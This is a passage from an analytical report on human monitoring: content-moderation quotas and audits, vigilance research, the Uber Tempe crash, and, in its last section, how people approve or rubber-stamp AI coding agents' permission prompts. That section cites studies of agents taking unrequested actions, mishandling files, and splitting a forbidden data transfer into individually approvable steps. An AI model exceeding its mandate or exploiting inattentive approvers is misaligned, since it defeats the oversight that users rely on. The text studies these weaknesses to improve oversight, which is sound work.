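Samples of that size are small for such a fine distinction. If a moderator's true rate of agreement with the auditor is *p* and the auditor checks *n* randomly chosen decisions, the score typically varies by √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 200, that is about one percentage point either way. A moderator whose true rate is 98% will, by chance, exceed four errors in 37% of months. One whose true rate is 96%, with twice as many errors, will still pass in about one month in ten. The weekly figures at Phoenix were noisier still because they came from samples of 50. Three errors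 put a moderator below 95%, and someone whose true rate is exactly 95% would make at least three in 46% of weeks.

When so much depends on two or three audited posts, it makes sense for moderators to contest every error. Clifford Jeudy, who worked for Cognizant in Tampa, Florida, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. He told Barrett that this was why the accuracy scores were never accurate. If an auditor marks six of 100 decisions as wrong and then withdraws four of those marks, the score rises from 94% to 98%, but by then the posts may long since have gone up or come down.

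Some of those reversals were surely right. Christopher Gray, one of the dismissed Dublin moderators, deleted an image of a baby with an adult's foot pressing on its chest because he took it to show a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked the deletion as an error and restored the picture. That decision was debatable, and an auditor who reconsiders may reach a better one. Other auditors may have changed rulings for worse reasons. An auditor at Phoenix said that five or six times in a year, moderators waited by his car and threatened to beat him up to make him change a ruling, and he started bringing a gun to work.

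Disputes would raise the scores even if auditors settled every one fairly. Moderators appeal when an auditor wrongly marks them down, but they have no reason to appeal when an auditor wrongly agrees with them. Appeals therefore correct only the audit mistakes that lower the score, and Miguel's heroin sale still counts as a success.

### What quotas do to care

Moderators in India reported having much less time per post than Miguel had. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators there and watched some of them work over screen-share. The moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds for each item, or 17 if the moderator takes an hour of breaks. They also had to be at least 95% accurate, according to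 the three researchers' article about the study, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025).

The moderators saved time in ways that changed what stayed online. On one platform, making a post less visible took four steps, while removing it took two. One moderator skipped posts that needed the four steps, so impersonations and other problem content stayed up until somebody else dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to delete such posts outright, which was quicker but harsher than the rules intended. Another moderator's supervisor had told her to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile. She did so without looking at the context, so her review added almost nothing to the software it was supposed to correct.

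Moderators also dealt first with content they could assess quickly and left complex cases waiting. This can raise a moderator's quality score even if their judgment stays the same. Suppose a moderator agrees with the auditor on 99% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones. If a fifth of the posts they review are hard, they score about 95%. If they leave enough hard posts waiting to reduce that share to a twentieth, they score about 98%.

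The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of behavior in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each and stops when a little more would cost as much as it earns. For two tasks:

*b*₁ = ∂*C*/∂*t*₁ and *b*₂ = ∂*C*/∂*t*₂

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the effort on each task, *C* is the burden of the total effort on the worker, in fatigue and lost time, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are what the worker earns from a little more effort on each. If both tasks draw on the same attention, an extra minute adds the same burden whichever task it goes to. The worker will then do both only if both pay equally, and will put all the effort into speed if speed pays more than care.

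The model also allows for people who would do some work well without a bonus. Gray said he began the job feeling that he was there to protect users. A worker like that may divide their time sensibly on a flat wage, but a bonus for speed can lead them to take less care. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, employers may do best to weaken the incentive on the task they can measure, or even to pay a fixed wage. Another remedy is to give easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people.

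Audits measure some of the care moderators take, but they cover few decisions. Facebook sampled about 55 of Miguel's 1,500 weekly decisions, or 3.7%. Suppose that an extra minute on a difficult post turns a wrong decision into a right one a fifth of the time. Miguel would then have to spend 136 extra minutes, enough time to review about 270 other posts, to avoid one audited error on average. The same 136 minutes would correct about 27 decisions for Facebook's users.

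The threat of dismissal over a handful of errors can make moderators very careful, even when few of their decisions are audited. But it only encourages care that the auditor can recognize. A moderator who spends two minutes working out that an apparent slur is a joke between friends will lose a point if the auditor spends ten seconds on the post and sees a slur.

Employers can also raise output by lengthening the time people spend reviewing. In 2020 Accenture told many of its North American moderators to spend 6.3 hours a day actively reviewing content instead of 5.5. The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time Viewing* quotes emails that attribute the change to a new contract with Facebook. At the same pace, the extra 48 minutes would mean about 15% more decisions. The affected teams included people who reviewed images of child abuse, and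 several said they had used the spare time to recover from what they saw. Facebook denied increasing its guidance on hours with any contractor, and Accenture said Facebook had not instructed it to make a change. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the change, so any effect on the decisions can only be inferred from what long exposure does to attention.

### Does speed make moderators less accurate?

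There is little direct evidence of how many more mistakes moderators make when they have 19 seconds per item instead of two minutes. The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the account of Valera Zaicev, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for CPL in Dublin. In his first year he had to complete 60 to 80 items a day, or one every six to eight minutes, and he worked in Facebook's own building alongside full-time staff who knew the region. CPL then moved him to another building and raised his target to 350 a day, or one every 82 seconds. He told Barrett that quality fell, and that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. His account fits Holmström and Milgrom's advice, because his first job gave difficult posts to specialists with a low quota. But he lost his expert colleagues at the same time as his quota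 rose, and either change could explain the decline.

Controlled studies have mostly measured moderation time for purposes other than testing quotas. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) tested whether explanations help professional moderators work faster. When moderators saw only the post, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. A quota of nineteen seconds would therefore give some moderators plenty of time to read short texts but force the slowest to work more than twice as fast as they normally do. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) compared groups who moderated hate speech with and without software that softened the wording. Some groups took longer, but accuracy did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that slower work is no more accurate, since the groups saw different versions of the text and had no quota.

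We can infer little from either result about how moderators judge a video in an unfamiliar dialect at the end of a shift. An experiment could settle the question by giving randomly chosen moderators different quotas for the same mix of posts, then having people who know neither the quota nor the original decision judge the posts again. Platforms have the staff and posts to run one. Until somebody does, the Indian interviews remain the best evidence. They show convincingly that quotas change which posts moderators handle and which button they press, but a sample of 16 people is too small to show how much the error rate changes.

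### The case for quotas and audits

Platforms defend this system mainly as a way to keep decisions consistent. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, told Barrett that specific rules make it possible to apply policies to billions of posts a day. The team wrote the rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. Two people who post the same insult should get the same treatment, whichever of 15,000 moderators sees it. Without audits, moderators would drift toward their own versions of the rules, and managers could not tell a thoughtful moderator from one who was streaming films at work, as some in Austin, Texas, reportedly did. Backlogs also do harm, because a violent video stays up while it waits for review.

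Facebook said that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed. Gray remembered daily plans that worked out to 600 to 800 items a shift. Both accounts could be true. Newton reported that Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily total fell into the 200s.

The consistency argument is sound as far as it goes, and a low score is informative. When a moderator and an auditor disagree about a post that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Phoenix was scoring 92% when Newton wrote, so its moderators and auditors must have averaged an error rate of at least 4%. The score sets no upper limit on that rate, because both could have agreed on wrong answers. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in November 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten.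 That is close to the disagreement rate at Phoenix, so there is no sign that the site's scores greatly overstated accuracy. Zuckerberg's figure does make a 98% target look far from what moderators achieved in practice.

Audits may not improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. Ames and colleagues studied the program in 2019 and found that quality review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. Legal opinions take far longer than decisions about social media posts, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that an organization can run a careful internal audit for years without reducing the errors that outsiders find.

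Agarwal and colleagues propose a check that does not rely on an auditor's sample. When a user appeals against a removal and the platform reverses it on the same evidence and rules, the platform has conceded a mistake. There are therefore at least as many wrongful removals as there are such reversals, however few users appeal. In their illustration, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of no more than 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals. The reversals amount to 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed its target. It would still have missed it if a third of the reversals were goodwill gestures rather than corrections of mistakes.

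The same logic would apply to a team of moderators, and it would catch a team whose auditors had agreed with its bad removals. But the people who hear appeals share the platform's training and may repeat its mistakes, so a low count of reversals doesn't show that the removals were correct. Appeals against removals also don't cover harmful posts that moderators left up. For those, the paper suggests a similar count based on later user reports.

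### Targets in 2026

Both Meta and TikTok are shifting content moderation to software. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). In July, the company made another round of cuts to the team that includes its moderators (The Straits Times, 2026, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*). Meta told reporters in June that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). For some formats, it wants AI's share to pass 90% by the end of the year.

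The coverage of these cuts gives no current quotas or error limits for the remaining moderators, so researchers have had to use old numbers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates how many moderators a platform would need, and bases its review rate on the 600 to 800 items a day in Barrett's 2020 report.

The old scores still matter because software has learned from the decisions that were scored. Meta trained its current review model on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). The Accenture staff whose reviewing time went up in 2020 included a team called Ground Truth, which helped train Facebook's moderation algorithms. If moderators and auditors made the same mistake, or moderators deleted posts because deleting was quicker, a model trained on their decisions may learn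 to do the same.

Meta said in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on violating content and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays accounts from the Guardian in which employees describe depleted teams and software that misses nuance, especially outside English. In its statement, Meta did not explain who decided what counted as a mistake. If auditors using the same rulebook made that judgment, a model trained on decisions that earlier auditors had approved would have an advantage, even on posts that everyone had got wrong.

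## Long shifts, rare failures and lost attention

A monitor's catch rate can fall without any instruction, quota or penalty. People who watch a nearly faultless machine for hours tend to miss more of its failures, an effect psychologists have measured since the Second World War. Employers influence how many failures are missed through ordinary decisions about shift length, the number of people on watch and their other duties.

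### Time on watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on airborne radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review. He built a test that reproduced only the monotonous part of the job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps. Participants watched for two hours and responded whenever they saw a double jump. They missed roughly one in six during the first half hour and more than one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not hold their attention for that long without mistakes.

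Researchers still disagree about whether watchers lose sensitivity, raise their thresholds or do both. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the argument to the early 1960s, when researchers began to apply signal detection theory. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that the usual experiments cannot settle it, partly because participants raise so few false alarms. One false alarm in 1,000 harmless moments gives a z-score of −3.09 and three give −2.75, so two extra false alarms lower the estimate of sensitivity, d′, by 0.34.

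### Rare targets

Monitors also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The images in such searches stay on the screen until the person answers, so the misses can't be blamed on a brief signal, as they can with Mackworth's pointer.

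*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a later experiment in enough detail to apply the earlier formulas. Participants found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.4%. On those averages, d′ hardly changes (about 2.3 and 2.4), while the threshold measure c rises from about 0.9 to 1.45. This means participants could distinguish targets about as well when they were rare, but needed stronger evidence before reporting one.

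Trained professionals show the same rare-target effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of them. Drivers watching road videos also miss hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found that this holds even for very dangerous hazards.

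### A higher threshold or a wandering mind

Most of the evidence suggests that rare targets shift people's threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because the most extreme results came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and a good test vehicle fails far less often than that.

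The threshold rose more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In one road-hazard experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only with feedback. A safety driver gets similar feedback all day, because each worrying moment that passes harmlessly confirms that it was fine to wait. Moderators rarely learn how a decision turned out, and their threshold may fall instead. In experiments, people who sort items into categories without feedback tend to widen a category as its members become scarcer. Moderators who did this would remove milder posts as serious violations declined, so their removal count would understate the improvement.

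*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenged the threshold account. The researchers had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. Once their models included mind wandering, target frequency added little to predictions of who would miss a target. The researchers did not conclude that mind wandering explains everything. Their best models outperformed the others by small margins, and such a conclusion would be hard to reconcile with two decades of other results.

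The two explanations are easy to confuse in a takeover log. The driver in the earlier example catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless moments. If this driver daydreams a third of the time and does nothing while daydreaming, the rates fall to 60% and 6.7%. As a result, d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.75 and c rises from 0 to 0.62. An analyst would report lower sensitivity and a higher threshold, although the driver's judgment while watching had not changed. The remedies differ, because telling drivers to take over sooner doesn't help a driver who isn't looking.

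### Trust in a reliable machine

People who monitor automation have another reason to look away, because the machine usually works reliably. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that experts are as prone to it as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The NTSB's final report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on their review to describe automation complacency as insufficient attention to an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The NTSB also cites evidence from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

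Calling monitors complacent when they miss a failure can be unfair. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should first work out how often a sensible person would check the system. Someone with several duties who checks a reliable system occasionally will miss some failures even with an ideal schedule. This defense works for a plant operator with ten dials to read, but it is weaker for a safety driver, whose main duty is to watch the road and who may have only two or three seconds to act.

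In 2013, Google let employees commute in self-driving prototypes on condition that they watched the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), and Google ended the trial within weeks. The safety drivers in China mostly said they stayed attentive, but their drives were short and went through busy streets.

### Why the figure improves faster than the system

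If a car that fails less often also makes its drivers less watchful, they catch a smaller share of its failures, so takeovers fall faster than failures. The catch rates below are invented but within the range of the laboratory results. Each row covers 100,000 miles and leaves out false alarms.

| Stage of development | Failures | Catch rate | Takeovers | Unhandled failures | Miles per failure | Miles per takeover |
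|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early software | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 | 500 | 556 |
| Failures halved | 100 | 75% | 75 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| Failures cut to a tenth | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 | 5,000 | 8,333 |

By the last row, the car is ten times better and the headline figure is fifteen times better. The middle row is more worrying. The car fails half as often, but the miss rate rises by a factor of 2.5, from 10% to 25%, so more failures go unhandled than before. This happens whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

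When a system improves a lot, people normally miss fewer failures in total, even though they pay less attention. In Wolfe's baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate quadrupled, so people would miss about a twelfth as many targets as before in the same number of bags. A much better car is therefore unlikely to become more dangerous just because its failures are rarer. The risk is greater when a company also cuts back on monitoring because the car has improved. Users of coding agents also catch a smaller share of mistakes under some conditions, though their work differs from a safety driver's.

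### Uber's test loops

Uber's test center in Tempe had 40 cars, 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. Employees told Wired that throughout 2017 the company's leaders wanted drivers to "crush miles", and by late that year Uber boasted of 84,000 miles a week.

Two former safety drivers described the work to CityLab shortly after the crash. They worked eight- to ten-hour shifts behind the wheel, with one scheduled half-hour lunch, and often repeated the same loop all day. Ryan Kelley, who worked in Pittsburgh, said he sometimes didn't trust himself in the car on night shifts. He felt that some managers wanted him to skip breaks. The other driver, who had worked on the loop where the crash later happened, said he could go an hour or two without taking over from the car, and would start to think he could look away because the car would react if anything happened.

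Uber had dismissed both men, Kelley over the disputed stop sign and the other for using his phone while the car was moving, so they had reasons to blame the job. Uber responded that drivers could take 10-to-15-minute breaks as often as they needed, without consequences. Its written rules, which the NTSB obtained, allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half hours, though they recommended one every two and a half. A February 2018 memo reminded supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being punished. Both the policy and the pressure Kelley felt could be real, since drivers who are free to stop may still believe that managers will mind.

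When Kelley started, each car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and called out hazards and signs, while the other checked on a laptop whether the system had detected them and wrote notes for the engineers. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test vehicles and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for a lone driver. Some employees told Wired they had heard the aim was to spread labor costs over more miles, but Uber said cost was not a factor. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

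Uber told CityLab that the second operator was there only to take notes and had never been responsible for safety. It said staff could add the notes from the car's logs after each trip. But the NTSB found that drivers working alone still had to record events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. One engineer compared this to watching a cellphone 10 to 15% of the time, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

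Kelley said the second person also watched the sidewalks and helped the driver stay alert. An informal lookout can make a large difference. Suppose two people each notice 75% of failures, independently of each other. Together they notice 94%. Removing one would raise the share of failures that nobody notices from 6% to 25%, and miles per takeover would rise by a quarter. The true effect was probably smaller, because two people in the same car are never fully independent and one of them was often looking at a laptop.

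Drivers who worked alone also found it harder to stay off their phones. Adam Caplinger, a driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day without a partner and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had started moving, which he did not remember, and Uber fired him. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors rarely checked the in-car video unless someone had reported a possible violation.

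### The warning and the crash

On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, the operations manager who later criticized disengagement counts, emailed the head of Uber's self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers, as The Information first reported. He wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February", usually because the driver or the technology had performed poorly. He also wrote that several drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained and were rarely fired for repeated infractions, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). He asked Uber to put a second person back in every car and to shrink the fleet. Uber later said that its internal safety review had covered the information in his email.

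According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller claimed in his email that drivers had to take control every one to three miles. This is hard to reconcile with the account of drivers lulled by an hour or two of uneventful driving, unless the cars did much better on loops they had repeated many times. If so, drivers may have had almost nothing to do on some routes, even though the fleet's average was poor.

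Five days after the email, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a car on an 11.2-mile loop that she had driven in self-driving mode more than 70 times. In 39 minutes on public roads that night, the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds. At 9:58 p.m. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, outside a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late to stop, and Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the driver. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

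Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. The in-car video shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it, including 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road one loop earlier. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

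Counting takeovers would not have identified Vasquez as a risk. Her downward glances averaged 2.56 seconds, according to Wired, and a delay that long is harmless for most problems on a quiet road. She had no reprimands, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The in-car camera could have revealed the glances, but investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her video before the crash.

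### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and having no adequate means of dealing with their complacency. It traced all three failings to a poor safety culture, and also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and had taken away a layer of protection, and that Uber's failure to check on its drivers made this worse.

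The investigators ruled out fatigue. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening and had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before. The crash therefore fits the research on rare failures and complacency better than the research on long watches, and it is not evidence that ten-hour shifts exhaust safety drivers.

Visual Expert, a site that analyzes human error in accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automation and then blaming the supervisor. The objection has some merit, since the NTSB described Vasquez's distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. But a driver who starts a television show is still responsible for doing so, even though an employer can foresee that some drivers will give in to boredom. The courts dealt only with the driver. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor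 found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The Tempe case shows that Uber weakened its monitoring, but not that it did so to improve a safety figure. Uber told CityLab that nobody should judge the safety of its testing by miles per intervention, and nothing in the NTSB's report or the press accounts links the staffing change to that number. The company's stated aim of running more cars is enough to explain the decision. The effect on Uber's figures is also unknown, because nobody has published takeover rates for the same software and routes with one operator and with two. However, Uber did use miles per intervention internally to track progress, and managers who used it that way after October 2017 were comparing cars with one operator to earlier cars with two.

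Uber returned to public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car, and the passenger now also acted as a second monitor. Uber limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two. When a driver looked away for several seconds, new cameras sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The cameras gave Uber a routine record of drivers' attention that did not depend on how often they took control of the car.

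## People approving the actions of AI agents

Most people who supervise AI agents do it in the middle of other work, unlike safety drivers and moderators, whose job is to watch a machine. A developer gives a coding agent a task, turns to something else, and comes back when the agent asks permission to run a command. The click that lets the agent continue also records that a human approved the action, and the record is the same whether the developer studied the command for a minute or never read it.

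### Plans, prompts and pull requests

People can check an agent's work at three stages. Before the agent starts, it may present a plan for the person to approve, reject or comment on. While it works, it can use a permission prompt to ask about a single action just before taking it. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, explains that in manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The last stage is code review, in which someone reads a proposed change to shared code, known as a pull request, before it takes effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for its plan and another for its pull request.

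Code review can't make up for careless answers to approval prompts, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

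Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported, so they may understate how common this is.

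### How a human can approve everything and read little

An organization can truthfully report that it requires human approval for every action its AI agents take and that it enforces this rule perfectly, even if hardly anyone reads the requests.

People can click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that permission systems should not treat them as a stable preference. Otherwise, a tool that learns from past approvals could stop asking about actions the user approved only because they were tired.

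Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

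Sometimes an action is dangerous because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who reads every word of the approval prompt still has no reason to refuse.

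People can also give permission in advance. A user who clicks "don't ask again" may approve thousands of later actions with one decision, and an organization could describe all of those actions as authorized by a human. In 80 of the file-handling reports, users had approved actions automatically, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 35 first wrote rules for what the assistant could do, must never do, or had to ask about. Participants in this group had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so a log would show a human decision behind 90% of them.

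Few organizations would be able to check their agents' actions afterwards. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, it published a measurement of how well people had been answering them. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous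 command could not run.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

By these counts, keeping the testers as a backstop behind auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, well below their average, so those commands were probably hard for people too.

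People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the older vigilance experiments, but fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved the other 874, so shorter sessions would not have fixed the problem.

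The decline may be partly due to who reached the later prompts. People who approve quickly get through more prompts in the same time. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the test at random. If it did not, the late tests may have included more of the hasty testers.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it gains when agents run with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The August article reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But the previous default was also Anthropic's, and the study reflects badly on it. The sample is also large enough that chance matters little. With 1,053 tests, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is about two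 percentage points either way.

A more serious limitation is that the testers were not working on their own code. They had no files to lose and didn't know the project well enough to recognize a command that was out of place. A developer whose own database is at risk might check more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A developer at work also has deadlines and may have been clicking "approve" for months. The study can't show whether, overall, the testers were more or less careful than developers would be.

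Auto mode's score depends on the commands in the test. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from its employees' real sessions, compared with 11% in the tester study. In the same article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It compares auto mode with how people typically answer prompts, which is the right comparison for choosing a default setting but not for deciding who should approve a change to a hospital's records.

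People can do better than 13.6% in other conditions. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In both experiments, bad requests were common and judging them was the participants' only task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to code and met one bad request among many harmless ones.

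Better information helped as well. Hossain and colleagues gave one group a display that repeated the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps:

| | Conventional prompt | Display of combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 45% | 76% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 14% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27 | 43 |

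By the formulas given earlier, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.26 to 1.77, and the threshold measure c falls from 0.75 to 0.19. People could tell good requests from bad ones more easily, and they were also readier to refuse. Each group had only 20 people. A plain chronological log of the same facts produced most of the gain. At 100 prompts a day, the better display would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and people would probably not keep that up for long.

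Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If manual users do riskier work, or if the safety systems flag the two kinds of session at different rates, the gap could have little to do with who approved the actions.

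### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve reflexively. That may well be true, but the rate is poor evidence for it, because a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe.

Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the share of dangerous requests that people approve, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then:

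approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who goes from catching every dangerous request to missing 86% of them raises the approval rate by less than 0.09 percentage points (0.001 × 0.86). Refusing 2% of harmless requests instead of 3% raises it by about one percentage point. The table applies the formula to 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

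| How the person answers | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger, refuses nothing else | 0 | 100 | 99.90% |
| Misses 86% of dangers, refuses nothing else | 0 | 14 | 99.99% |
| Catches every danger, refuses 3% of harmless requests | 2,997 | 100 | 96.90% |
| Misses 86% of dangers, refuses 3% of harmless requests | 2,997 | 14 | 96.99% |
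| Refuses 3% of all requests at random, unread | 2,997 | 3 | 97.00% |

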